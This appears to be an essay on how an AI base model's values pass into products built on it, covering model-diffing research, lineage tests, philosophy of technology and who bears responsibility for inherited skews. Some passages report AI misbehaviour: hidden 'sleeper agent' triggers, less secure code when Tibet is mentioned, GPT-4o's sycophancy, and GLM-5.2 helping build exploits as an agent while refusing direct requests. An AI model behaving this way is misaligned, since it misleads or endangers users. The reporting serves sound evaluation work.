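As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A crosscoder is a separate, smaller network that learns to describe the activations of two models with one dictionary of features, using only a few features at a time. A feature might respond to legal language, for example, or to requests the model should refuse. Ordinary crosscoders tend to find features that both models share. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. Leaving out a secondary term, training minimises

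$$\lVert X^A - \hat{X}^A_{\text{A-only + shared}} \rVert^2 + \lVert X^B - \hat{X}^B_{\text{B-only + shared}} \rVert^2$$

where *X* stands for a model's real activations and *X̂* for the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. Features reserved for model A can't help to reconstruct model B, so they are free to capture what is peculiar to A.

The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from web text and chats. One of the features reserved for Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen usually refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it responded with propaganda when they strengthened this feature and more truthfully when they weakened it. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.

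In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the researchers found a similar Party-alignment feature in the DeepSeek model. This is only partly independent confirmation, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3 8B. They also found a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals over copyright. Earlier work had led them to expect political features but not this one, so it is the best evidence that the method can reveal features researchers weren't looking for.

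The computing is affordable for models of this size, but sorting the results is harder. The dictionary had 131,072 features, and most of those reserved for one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken used automatic descriptions to pick out potentially worrying features, then strengthened and weakened them to see what changed. Some features also varied between training runs. In the Llama and Qwen comparison, the Party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only four. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screen, followed by ordinary tests. The method also had trouble comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, so builders should not rely on it to check what their own training changed.

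### Finding out what a model is built on

If a supplier won't name its base model, a lineage test may identify it, and the builder can then look for published results on that base. These tests are most reliable when both sets of weights are available. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Its tests still worked when one model had been fine-tuned at length.

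Such tests detect inherited weights, so they can miss distillation. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) perfectly separated fine-tuned, compressed and pruned descendants from other models in a benchmark of small models. Their method classes a distilled model as unrelated to its teacher, because it has none of the teacher's weights. A model that tests negative may therefore still have learned from DeepSeek's answers.

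Often the builder can only send prompts to the suspect model. *Stemma* (2026) handles this case if the builder has the suspected base model and can read its token probabilities, which is possible for any open-weight model. It assumes that the supplier is not trying to evade the test. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes Model Provenance Testing, which checks whether two models' next-token predictions agree more than those of models known to be unrelated. This test can show that two models are related, but not which came first. According to *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025), methods based on outputs are sensitive to randomness, and a supplier can defeat them by paraphrasing.

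Open training data also lets a builder test whether one model was derived from another, provided the builder knows the order in which the original model saw that data. Later training examples leave stronger traces than earlier ones, so *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) checks whether a suspect model's behaviour correlates with that order.

A value test can incidentally show that two models are related. In the GYROval results, two Russian models, YandexGPT and Alice AI LLM, gave exactly the same proportion of each answer on all 214 questions that both could answer, so they are probably the same model under two names.

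### What CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 adds

Published evaluations can cover tests that most builders could not run. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined the Chinese open-weight model's capabilities, its resistance to attack and how readily it helps with dangerous requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted attempts to hijack it through emails and documents better than the other open-weight models it tested. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did. Z.ai had published no results of its own on either subject.

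A builder who tests a model's values only by asking direct questions can get the wrong idea of what the model is willing to do. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with a cyberattack, but it never refused in ten tasks that had it develop working exploits step by step as an agent.

The assessment has no test of political narratives, although CAISI had published censorship scores for earlier DeepSeek and Kimi models. A builder would need to consult more than one other study for this, because GLM models did well on the English-only InfoOps Bench but much worse on CEIAS's Mandarin questions.

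CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and notes that Z.ai's API or another host might give different results. Before its evaluation, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. A builder should also reproduce published scores before testing values, because a faulty installation could look like a difference between models.

### What the tests can miss

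A model may behave differently only when a rare phrase or situation appears. Researchers have deliberately trained such "sleeper agent" models, but a trigger can also be an ordinary word: DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet. If one in 10,000 requests triggers the behaviour, a test with 550 random prompts has about a 5% chance of including one. Even if all 550 results are clean, the problem could still occur in about one request in 200. Builders can improve the odds of finding a trigger by adding names, places and customer types that might matter, but they can't test every possible trigger.

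Providers can also update hosted models without notice after the test. Nguyen and Ahmad point out this risk, though they saw no such drift in their own data. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made it overly sycophantic, and a company using an automatically updated version would have received the change without choosing it. A builder can request a fixed version where the provider offers one and rerun a small set of prompts every week. Downloaded weights stay the same, but a company that rents an open-weight model from a host still depends on the host's settings.

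Values that nobody at the company has noticed are the hardest to test. A team that regards moving away for work as normal may never think to ask the model about a move that would leave an ageing parent behind. Crosscoders can help with open-weight models, and so can reading a random sample of full answers without a scoring sheet. Having people outside the team write some of the prompts also helps, particularly people from the countries and groups the product will serve. After launch, the builder can use complaints to find questions it missed and add them to the tests for its next base model.

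## Whether the choice of a base is a choice of values

Testing for values takes staff time, and a builder whose product already works might ask why it should bother. One answer is that choosing a base model is partly an ethical decision. The argument goes like this:

1. Base models differ in what they favour, recommend and refuse on questions that facts alone do not settle.
2. Some of these differences reach the people who use the finished product.
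3. The builder could have chosen a different base.
4. The differences affect people who have no say in the choice.
5. Anyone whose choice affects people in this way should take their interests into account.
6. So a builder needs moral reasons for its choice of base as well as technical ones.

The first four steps are empirical claims. The fifth is a weak moral principle that few people would reject. Under it, the builder should consider the effect on others, but cost or capability may outweigh that effect.

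The claim that bases differ has the best support. The Llama and Gemma results and the censorship in Chinese models support it, as does *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), which gave twelve leading models more than 300,000 generated scenarios that forced a choice between values. Different model families systematically prioritized different values.

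The evidence that differences between base models reach users is good but incomplete. A base model's leanings tend to persist when later training does not address them, and most companies do no post-training. But the experiments on persistence measured only what the models wrote. They did not follow a difference between two bases into two commercial products to see what users then did.

Builders usually have a choice, as Cursor did, but they have less of one if every capable candidate leans the same way. Depending on the product, the differences between bases may affect people who had no say in the choice, such as a job applicant ranked by a recruitment tool or a parent whose child is advised by an app to move away. Users can stop using an app, but they often don't know which base it has.

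### Winner on technical choices that settle political ones

The idea that a technical design can settle a political question is older than language models. The political theorist Langdon Winner set it out in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). His best-known example is a group of roughly 200 low bridges on Long Island. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building, supposedly made them too low for buses to keep poor and Black people away from a public beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed that story in 1999, but Winner's argument does not depend on it.

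The mechanical tomato harvester is a better comparison for base models because nobody seems to have intended its social effects. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton. It cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Winner argues that a design can favour some people over others without anyone planning it, and that judging it only by efficiency misses this.

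A company that builds a career-advice app on Llama because it is cheap to run is in a similar position. Meta presumably did not set out to make a model that ranks agency words higher than Gemma does, and the company did not choose Llama for that leaning. If the leaning carries over into the app's advice, users will get it whether or not anyone intended it. Political censorship in a Chinese base is closer to the Moses story because somebody did intend it, but a builder who picks that base for its price still passes the censorship on unintentionally.

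Winner's argument fits some leanings better than others. By "politics" he means arrangements of power and authority, and a preference for the word "freedom" is not such an arrangement. But a recruitment tool that ranks assertive applicants above cooperative ones affects who gets power and income. So does the choice between open and closed weights, because the developer of a closed model can change or withdraw it while others depend on it. Winner discusses a similar choice in energy, where advocates of solar power argue that it suits local control better than nuclear power does.

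Winner also argues that people have the most freedom when they first adopt a technology, because investment and habit later fix the choice in place. This is only partly true of base models. Harvey trained its added weights for Kimi K3, and they would not work on another base, but its practice assignments and checklists would carry over. Replacing a base is much easier than rebuilding 200 bridges, so the first choice matters less, but keeping a bad one is harder to excuse.

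Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *The Only Way is Ethics*, apply Winner's argument to language models. They argue that designers who do not reflect on their decisions are complicit in the avoidable consequences. But a builder could avoid a leaning by choosing another base only if some suitable base lacked it.

### Rudner and Douglas on the risk of error

Winner's argument is easiest to apply when the builder knows how two bases differ. More often the builder has some test results and must decide whether they are good enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that such decisions involve value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough. In the passage that Wavell quotes, Rudner writes that the amount depends on "how serious a mistake would be".

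Suppose the career-advice company has tested a base and puts the probability that it has a harmful skew at *p*. Let *L* be the harm from using a base that turns out to be skewed, and *K* the cost of rejecting one that was fine, for example by paying for a more expensive model. Accepting the base has the lower expected cost if *pL* is less than (1 − *p*)*K*, which means

$$p < \frac{K}{K + L}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the company can accept the base as soon as a skew is less likely than not. If a skewed product would be 99 times worse, the company should accept the base only when *p* is below 1%, and it will need far more test questions to show that. Tests can't measure *L*, so the company has to judge how bad it is for users to get slanted advice about their families, compared with a higher bill for itself.

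Rudner's argument is controversial as an account of science. Wavell objects that it covers only hypotheses people accept for practical purposes, such as medicine, and not those they accept purely to advance knowledge. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replies that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, because they can report probabilities and let others decide. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's original argument but defends a version of it for scientists who advise governments.

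Neither reply helps a builder, because choosing a base is a practical decision. A company has to use one model or another and can't stop at assigning probabilities. Rudner's conclusion is therefore safer here than in the field he wrote about.

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Heather Douglas describes how philosophers tried to keep values out of science by letting them influence only the discovery of ideas, while reason and evidence alone justified those ideas. Several philosophers in the 1950s and 1960s saw that this did not fully work. Douglas's wider work applies Rudner's point to earlier stages of research, when scientists choose methods and classify unclear evidence, because mistakes there also have consequences.

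A builder also has to make a value judgment when testing a base. Suppose a model writes, "Most people in your position would take the job, but only you can decide." A grader could label this neutral or slanted. Labelling such answers neutral raises the risk of missing a real skew, while labelling them slanted raises the risk of rejecting a good base. Someone has to decide which mistake is worse before the answers can be scored.

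Douglas also holds that values can help set how much evidence is enough but can't replace evidence. A company that wants Kimi K3 for its price may accept a small risk of skew, but it must not treat an ambiguous result as clean because it wants the discount.

### When many products share one base

One app with a leaning affects its own users, but if hundreds of apps share a base, people may meet the same leaning across the apps they use. When many decision-makers use the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture.

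Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even when the algorithm is better than what it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or use a more accurate algorithm available to both.

A small example, calculated with one of the paper's ranking models, shows how this works. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. Each firm's recruiters rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The two hires are worth 2.483 in total on average if both firms use their recruiters, but 2.472 if both use the algorithm. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. The total falls because the second firm to hire must take the next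 name on the same list, including any mistakes, instead of using an independent ranking.

The loss in this example is under half a percent, and later work suggests that it is rarely large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk. The most thorough reply to the critics is Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm, and that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find. They give more weight to the worry that a shared system will stop trying unfamiliar options, because everyone learns from the same record of past choices.

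Their reply about jobs doesn't apply to advice. Career apps can tell any number of people to move away, so a leaning in a shared base can push everyone who asks in the same direction. A shared base also makes second opinions less useful, because someone who checks one app's advice against another's may be consulting the same base twice.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured this kind of overlap. Their measure compares how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if the failures were unrelated:

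$$H = \frac{P(\text{all systems fail the person})}{P(\text{system 1 fails}) \times \cdots \times P(\text{system } k \text{ fails})}$$

If two systems each fail 20% of people and the failures are unrelated, both will fail 4% of people and *H* is 1. If they fail exactly the same people, the figure is 20% and *H* is 5.

In experiments with credit and census data, the failures of models trained on exactly the same examples usually overlapped more than those of models trained on different examples from the same source. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. On two tasks with photographs of celebrities, the failures of models built on a shared foundation model, CLIP, overlapped less than those of models trained from scratch. Among models that shared a foundation, the overlap was greatest when the builder left the foundation unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top, and full fine-tuning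 reduced it.

By analogy, products that only add a prompt to a shared base model should be more alike than products that fine-tune it, but these experiments did not test that. They also used much smaller models than today's and counted errors on questions with right answers.

Scale adds little to the argument for a small builder, because one more app on a popular base barely changes what the public encounters. It matters more for large builders, and for governments and other big customers whose decisions cover many products at once.

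### Are the differences too small, or too easy to change?

Even a modest difference between bases can affect many people. One base could recommend the better-paid job 8 percentage points more often than another. If 100,000 users of an app each asked that question once, about 8,000 more of them would be advised to take the better-paid job with the first base than with the second. The gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models was medium-sized, and it was measured in rankings of single words. Other differences are large, such as DeepSeek's censorship of Chinese political subjects.

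Still, the sceptic is right about many products. The choice needs moral reasons, but those reasons may be weak. If the measured difference between two bases is tiny and one costs half as much, the developer should probably choose the cheaper one.

There is good evidence that post-training and prompts partly determine what users see. Targeted fine-tuning can overwrite opinions, and Trhlik and colleagues found that the writing task can change a model's choices. Another sceptic might conclude that the base hardly matters, but neither training nor a prompt is likely to correct a leaning that nobody has noticed. The objection is strongest for a company that has found the leaning, changed it and tested the result, but that company has already treated its model's values as something it needs to deal with.

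### Are models converging?

If all models give much the same answers, the builder has little to choose between. The best-known evidence is from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, from China, and GPT-4o, from the United States, scored 81% and used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

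Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores look more alarming than they should. The scores were originally compared with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are about 11% similar. But two answers to the same request score about 70% even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Some convergence remained after this correction, since the original pairs scored above 80% two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. People have also called time a river since antiquity, and there is no good comparison with human answers.

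One-word answers avoid the problem of measuring similarity. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one example from each of 95 categories, and also to pick any word. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the freely chosen words. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. But virtues were the least concentrated category of all, with the most common answer, "honesty", at only 23%. Naming a virtue is very different from acting on one, but the result suggests that models' agreement on a category like trees is a poor guide to whether they share values.

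Where models converge, changing the base or adding a little training may not help. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained Llama on about a thousand examples, none of which contained a metaphor about time. The model still preferred to call time a river. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no visible effect, and the model learned the comparison only after five to seven copies were included. The team concludes that pretraining probably creates these preferences and fine-tuning reveals them.

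Whether models differ in their politics depends on how researchers test them. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voting questionnaire, and all landed in a narrow area left of the parliament's centre. The leading models agreed with one another more than politicians from the same party did. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries for 48 real referendums. One refused to vote on nearly all of them. Among the other eight, agreement with the actual results ranged from 60% for Grok to 98% for GPT-5.4. Grok voted yes on only three proposals and Mistral on eight, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

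GPT-5.4 may have done so well partly because it was trained on the published results, but that would not explain why Grok opposed nearly everything. A builder who looked only at the questionnaire would have thought these models interchangeable, but a product that helps people assess concrete proposals would have behaved very differently depending on which one it used.

Other studies also find both similarities and differences between models. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left by similar amounts, while Grok had no significant leaning on average. Parikh cites a dashboard from the Center for AI Safety on which models rank the world almost identically when they have to choose. But the stress tests with 300,000 scenarios found consistent differences between model families. Most likely, models share a broad outlook but differ on particular trade-offs and subjects.

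The values that models share are still a leaning. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites research finding that models' values resemble those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A builder in Jakarta or Lagos can't avoid this leaning by switching bases if all of them have it. The third step of the argument therefore fails for such a leaning, and the ethical question becomes whether to train against it. Convergence also worsens the worry about scale, because products with different bases would then push their users the same way.

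### No neutral base, and the charge of national rivalry

Every base leans one way or another on something, so a builder has to choose between imperfect options and needs reasons to prefer one. Leanings differ in size and subject, so one base can be close to even-handed on the questions that will come up in a product while another is not. A leaning may even suit the product. A company making an app for young children, for example, might reasonably want a model that favours care over ambition.

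Since no base is neutral, nobody can fairly condemn a builder just because its base has a leaning. A critic has to show that a better option was available, or that the builder could have reduced the harm.

Talk of values is sometimes a cover for national rivalry, as critics charge. US officials have mixed concern about Chinese censorship with boasts about American dominance. But a bad motive for raising a concern doesn't make the concern unfounded, and researchers in Slovakia and elsewhere have also measured the censorship. American models have leanings too. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek differ in their leanings on politics, ideology and international alliances.

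Nationality is also a poor substitute for testing. On Barmettler's Swiss questionnaire, a model's country of origin did not predict its position. Chinese models differ sharply from Western ones on Tiananmen, but apparently not on a Swiss minimum wage. A builder who cares about values should test every candidate the same way. A builder who tests only the Chinese candidates is probably worried about something else, such as security or a likely change in the law. That may be a good reason, but the builder should state it openly.

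### A code formatter and a counselling chatbot

The argument that choosing a base model means choosing values is weak for a product such as a code formatter, which tidies spacing and line breaks, and strong for one such as a counselling chatbot, which talks to people about their jobs, marriages and families.

| Question | Code formatter | Counselling chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Does the product meet contested questions? | Almost never | In most conversations |
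| Would a leaning in the base reach users? | Hardly, because the program must do the same thing afterwards | Probably, unless training or a prompt deals with it |
| Could the builder choose another base? | Yes | Yes, but the candidates may share some leanings |
| Who is affected without a say? | Almost nobody | Users, who may be in distress, and their partners, parents and children |
| How bad is an undetected mistake? | Usually minor, and an automatic check can catch it | Possibly serious, and hard for anyone to notice |

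A builder can justifiably choose a model for the formatter on speed, accuracy and price. The choice might raise other moral concerns, such as energy use, but these are unrelated to the model's values. Asking for a values test here would waste money and make people take such tests less seriously elsewhere.

With the chatbot, the difference between agency and communion matters beyond word lists because it could affect the advice users get. A user who asks whether to stop speaking to a difficult brother could hear mostly about protecting their own goals or mostly about repairing the relationship. Either answer can be sensible, but *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a study of models' values in everyday dilemmas, warns that models may consistently amplify some values and suppress others, which would suit some users better than others. Nobody has shown that the gap between Llama and Gemma carries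 over to counselling, so the builder would have to test for it. The builder should also demand more evidence before accepting a base, because a mistake could do serious harm.

A responsible counselling company would probably also fine-tune its model on examples of good counselling, and its choice of examples would need the same moral scrutiny. The base would then matter most in conversations nobody planned for, such as when a user who came to talk about work starts asking about religion or whether to have children.

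Most products fall between these two, and one product can contain both kinds of task. A legal assistant, for example, might handle both leases and asylum claims.

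## Who is responsible for values inherited from a base

When a chatbot built on someone else's model gives slanted advice, the model's developer, the chatbot's builder and the deployer can all blame one another. A public body, such as a health authority, may also have paid for the product. If the choice of base model affects the chatbot's values, which of them is responsible for the advice?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. A person must have helped cause the outcome, been able to foresee it, and been free to act differently. Someone can profit from a harm without being at fault, so profit is not one of the conditions, but it is a good reason to make a party help pay for checks and repairs.

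| Party | Part in causing the skew | What it can know | What it can change | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer | Trained the model, though it may not have intended the skew | Its data, rater instructions and test results, but not every use | The model itself, in the next release | Fees, or market share if the weights are free |
| Downstream builder | Brought the skew to these users by choosing the base | Its users, the questions they ask and its own test results | The base, further training, prompts and filters | Sales |
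| Deployer | Exposed particular people to it | How people use the product and what they complain about | Settings, warnings and whether to use the product | Lower costs or a better service |
| Public buyer | Paid for the product | What suppliers disclose, and any tests it pays for | Which product it buys and on what terms | Savings or better services, but no profit |

A party can rank high in one column and low in another. Meta caused Llama's lean towards agency words, presumably without knowing about it. A builder who finds that lean by testing did not cause it, but can correct it for its own users. Blame for past harm depends mostly on what a party caused and could have foreseen, while the duty to act now depends on what it knows and can change. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar division for regulated industries, based on each party's "contribution, knowledge,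 control, and preventive capacity". The regulated firm that uses the system would still have the main responsibility.

### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to say who is to blame. Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about public officials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. A standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports, and investigators found it hard to blame any one person.

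*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits the problem of many hands, which Nissenbaum, one of its co-authors, had earlier described at four levels. No one person in a company makes every decision, separate teams write separate parts of a program, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail. A pretrained model makes responsibility harder to assign because many people have already shaped it by the time a builder adopts it.

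Blame is harder to assign when many people contribute to a harm, but it doesn't disappear. Many of the people involved with the Therac-25 could have acted differently, and Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem. With a base model, part of the tracing is easy because the builder can compare its product's answers with those of the unmodified base. Finding out which team at the upstream developer was responsible is much harder.

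Nissenbaum also warned that developers escape blame by treating errors as "bugs" that nobody can prevent. A builder could likewise use the fact that no base is neutral as an excuse.

### How developers pass responsibility along

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems about their responsibility for harm. The participants included employees of eight companies, from startups to firms with more than 100,000 workers, as well as university researchers and open-source contributors. They readily acknowledged possible harms, but almost always thought someone else in the supply chain should deal with them.

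People far from the end user tended to see their work as neutral. One compared it to making a machine that makes pipe, which somebody else uses for gun barrels. An engineer in the middle of the chain had built translation demos from open-source models. He did not take full responsibility for the software framework, because he had not built it, and he thought the client was ultimately responsible for biased translations. A technical lead closer to the customer, at a virtual-reality company with defence clients, was glad programme managers kept him away from users. He also distrusted Facebook, whose headsets his product needed, and described relying on them as "putting our foundation on sand".

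The translation engineer's position most resembles that of a builder who starts from a base model. He disclaimed responsibility for both the flaws he inherited and the harm his work might later cause.

Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that people can work on one without understanding the rest. Modularity is good engineering, but it encourages people to treat ethics as one more part that someone else will supply. Some teams gave the ethics work to contractors. One contractor wrote a team's first model card, which may help explain why cards contain so little about values. Growth made the problem worse, and one participant who knew all his current clients doubted he could keep track of 10,000.

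Some participants did act on their concerns. One team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn face detection software into software that identifies people, although a determined user could still have trained such a system. Another participant watched a client's videos of garment workers on 15-hour shifts and worried that her team's software would report their breaks as idleness. The team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew.

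The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, so the study can't show how common these attitudes are. It also predates the rush to build products on large language models. But the incentives it describes remain, and a base model is an unusually large component to take from someone else.

Two of the remedies that Widder and Nafus propose would suit base models. Each company could add what it learns to a model card passed along with the model, so that the next builder doesn't have to rediscover a skew. Customers could also ask suppliers harder questions and make the answers binding by contract. Widder and Nafus also propose abandoning general-purpose parts and developing software slowly with the people it will affect, but that would rule out most uses of a base model.

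### When building on a flawed base is a wrong

A builder who passes on a skew might be helping somebody else to do wrong, or doing wrong itself. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), the doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as a causal, or potentially causal, contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. Their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) sets three minimum conditions:

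- the person contributes voluntarily
- the person knows that they are contributing, or is culpably ignorant of it
- the person knows that the other party's act is wrong, or is culpably ignorant of that

The person does not have to share the wrongdoer's aims. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives their formula for blame as

$$\text{blame} = (R \times B \times C) + (R \times S)$$

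Here *R* measures how voluntarily and knowingly the person acted, *B* how bad the wrong was, *C* how much the person contributed, and *S* how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint has an *R* of zero and bears no blame. A builder who picks a censored model because it is cheap doesn't share the censors' purpose, so *S* is zero and only the first term counts. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows that a builder can be to blame without wanting the skew, and that the blame is small if the harm or the contribution is small.

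Complicity also requires that someone else did wrong. Political censorship meets this condition if hiding the Tiananmen killings is wrong. A news app that runs on an uncorrected DeepSeek model helps hide them, perhaps from readers Chinese censors could not otherwise reach. The censorship is also so widely reported that the app's maker should know about it.

Llama's lean towards agency is different, because Meta did not obviously wrong anyone by releasing a model with it. A counselling company that lets this lean distort its advice is therefore not Meta's accomplice. If the company does wrong, it does so by being careless towards the people it serves.

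In *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation*, Brock (2016) applies Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity to people who buy sweatshop goods. Brock assumes that reasonable consumers know in general how such goods are made, and leaves open how far they should investigate each purchase. By the same standard, a builder should at least know about widely reported skews in its base model. A builder also has more power than a shopper, because it can correct a skew before it reaches anyone, while the worker has already suffered by the time someone buys the shirt.

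Using a flawed base can still be the right choice. Lepora and Goodin write that complicity "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation" (quoted in a review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*). A charity might find only one affordable model that works well in a local language, and people might be worse off without the service. The charity would still have what Lepora and Goodin call "a case to answer", and should reduce the harm where it can.

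### How much a builder should have to check

Whether a builder's ignorance is culpable depends on how much they should have found out. That standard shouldn't be too demanding, because no one can have a duty to discover what they have no means of discovering. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that suppliers may keep what they know about a risk confidential, or may not know about it themselves. Both problems are common with base models, whose developers rarely publish their instructions to raters or test for political leanings.

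A UK government impact assessment, quoted in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), expects small firms to have fewer resources to check whether the models they use comply with copyright rules. Values are probably harder to check than copyright compliance because there is no agreed standard for them. A small firm may also have only two or three affordable models to choose from, and little chance of persuading a dominant supplier to change one.

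The upstream developer knows most about the model and can correct a skew for everyone at once. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts who was responsible for addressing 24 risks from AI. For nearly all the risks, the median expert rated developers of general-purpose models as highly or primarily responsible, and never rated users above moderately responsible. These are opinions about broad risks, though, and some experts may not have had contested values in mind.

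One argument for expecting more of the builder is that it knows who will use the product and what they are likely to ask, while the upstream developer can't. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that upstream developers have more indirect than direct responsibility for social bias, because its effects depend on the setting and nobody can remove all of it from a general-purpose model. On this view, their main duty is to report what they find. The evidence that base models pass on their leanings makes that duty more important, but the builder still has to find out how those leanings affect its own product.

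*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) similarly holds those who train a model responsible for how they shaped it, and those who provide or deploy it responsible for the application, the audience, the safeguards and the warnings. The paper compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides and odds set by its developer. A clear warning about a rare, harmful result can shift responsibility to the person who rolls the die anyway. A developer who publishes a model's leanings would therefore pass much of the responsibility to builders, but one who knows about them and doesn't disclose them would not.

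Ignorance is also a poor excuse when checking is easy, and a basic test of a model's answers costs under $100 and takes a few days of staff time. Philosophers disagree about whether a person who failed to check is to blame for what they later do as a result. Holly Smith, quoted in *In Defense of Moderation*, raises the objection that they can't be, because they did not know the later act was wrong. The moderate view holds that they are to blame for it to some degree. Both sides can accept that skipping the check was wrong, so the dispute does little to excuse a builder who skipped it.

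### A health chatbot with an inherited skew

Suppose a company with eight employees makes a chatbot for people with serious illnesses. It fine-tunes an open-weight model on 5,000 conversations about symptoms and appointments. A regional health authority pays for the chatbot, and clinics offer it to patients.

Three months later, a nurse notices that when people with advanced cancer ask whether to have more chemotherapy, the chatbot usually encourages it and seldom mentions comfort care. The treatment might give them a few more months but would have severe side effects, so the right choice depends partly on what each patient values. The company tests 200 versions of the question, and the chatbot favours treatment in 74% of its answers. The unmodified base does so in 72%, and a similar model from another developer in 48%. The chatbot therefore inherited almost all of the skew from its base,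 and the company could have chosen a base with much less of it.

Before release, the upstream developer should have published any leanings it knew of and answered the company's questions about them. If it had advertised the model for health advice, it should also have tested common medical dilemmas such as this one, though it could not have tested them all.

The company had the most responsibility, because it chose to offer the model to seriously ill people. It should have asked doctors and patients which questions have no single right answer. In a similar example in the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), consulting medical professionals and patient groups reveals that they care more about understanding a system than about a small gain in accuracy. Questions about stopping treatment were easy to foresee, so the company should have tested two or three candidate bases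 on them. It should also have told the health authority which base it chose and what it had not tested.

The clinics should have tried the chatbot with their own staff, directed patients to a doctor for treatment decisions and given them a way to report problems. The health authority should have asked for evidence before paying. It had more money than the company and could have funded the tests itself.

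The title of *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, by Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, is a useful checklist for what to do after the discovery. The same day, the company should stop the chatbot from advising on chemotherapy, which a filter can do, and tell the clinics and the health authority. It can then retrain the model on balanced examples or switch to another base, and test again.

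The clinics should first contact patients who asked the question and have not yet decided, because a conversation with a doctor can still help them. They should also give an honest explanation to patients who have already had the treatment, although some would have chosen it anyway. The upstream developer should check the finding, warn other builders and address the skew in its next release, since it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. The health authority should find out which of its other products use the same base.

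The company should bear much of the cost because it was careless and earned money from the product. The upstream developer should share it if it knew of the skew and kept quiet. If the company keeps selling the chatbot unchanged, it can no longer claim ignorance. A clinic that knowingly keeps offering the unchanged chatbot becomes complicit.

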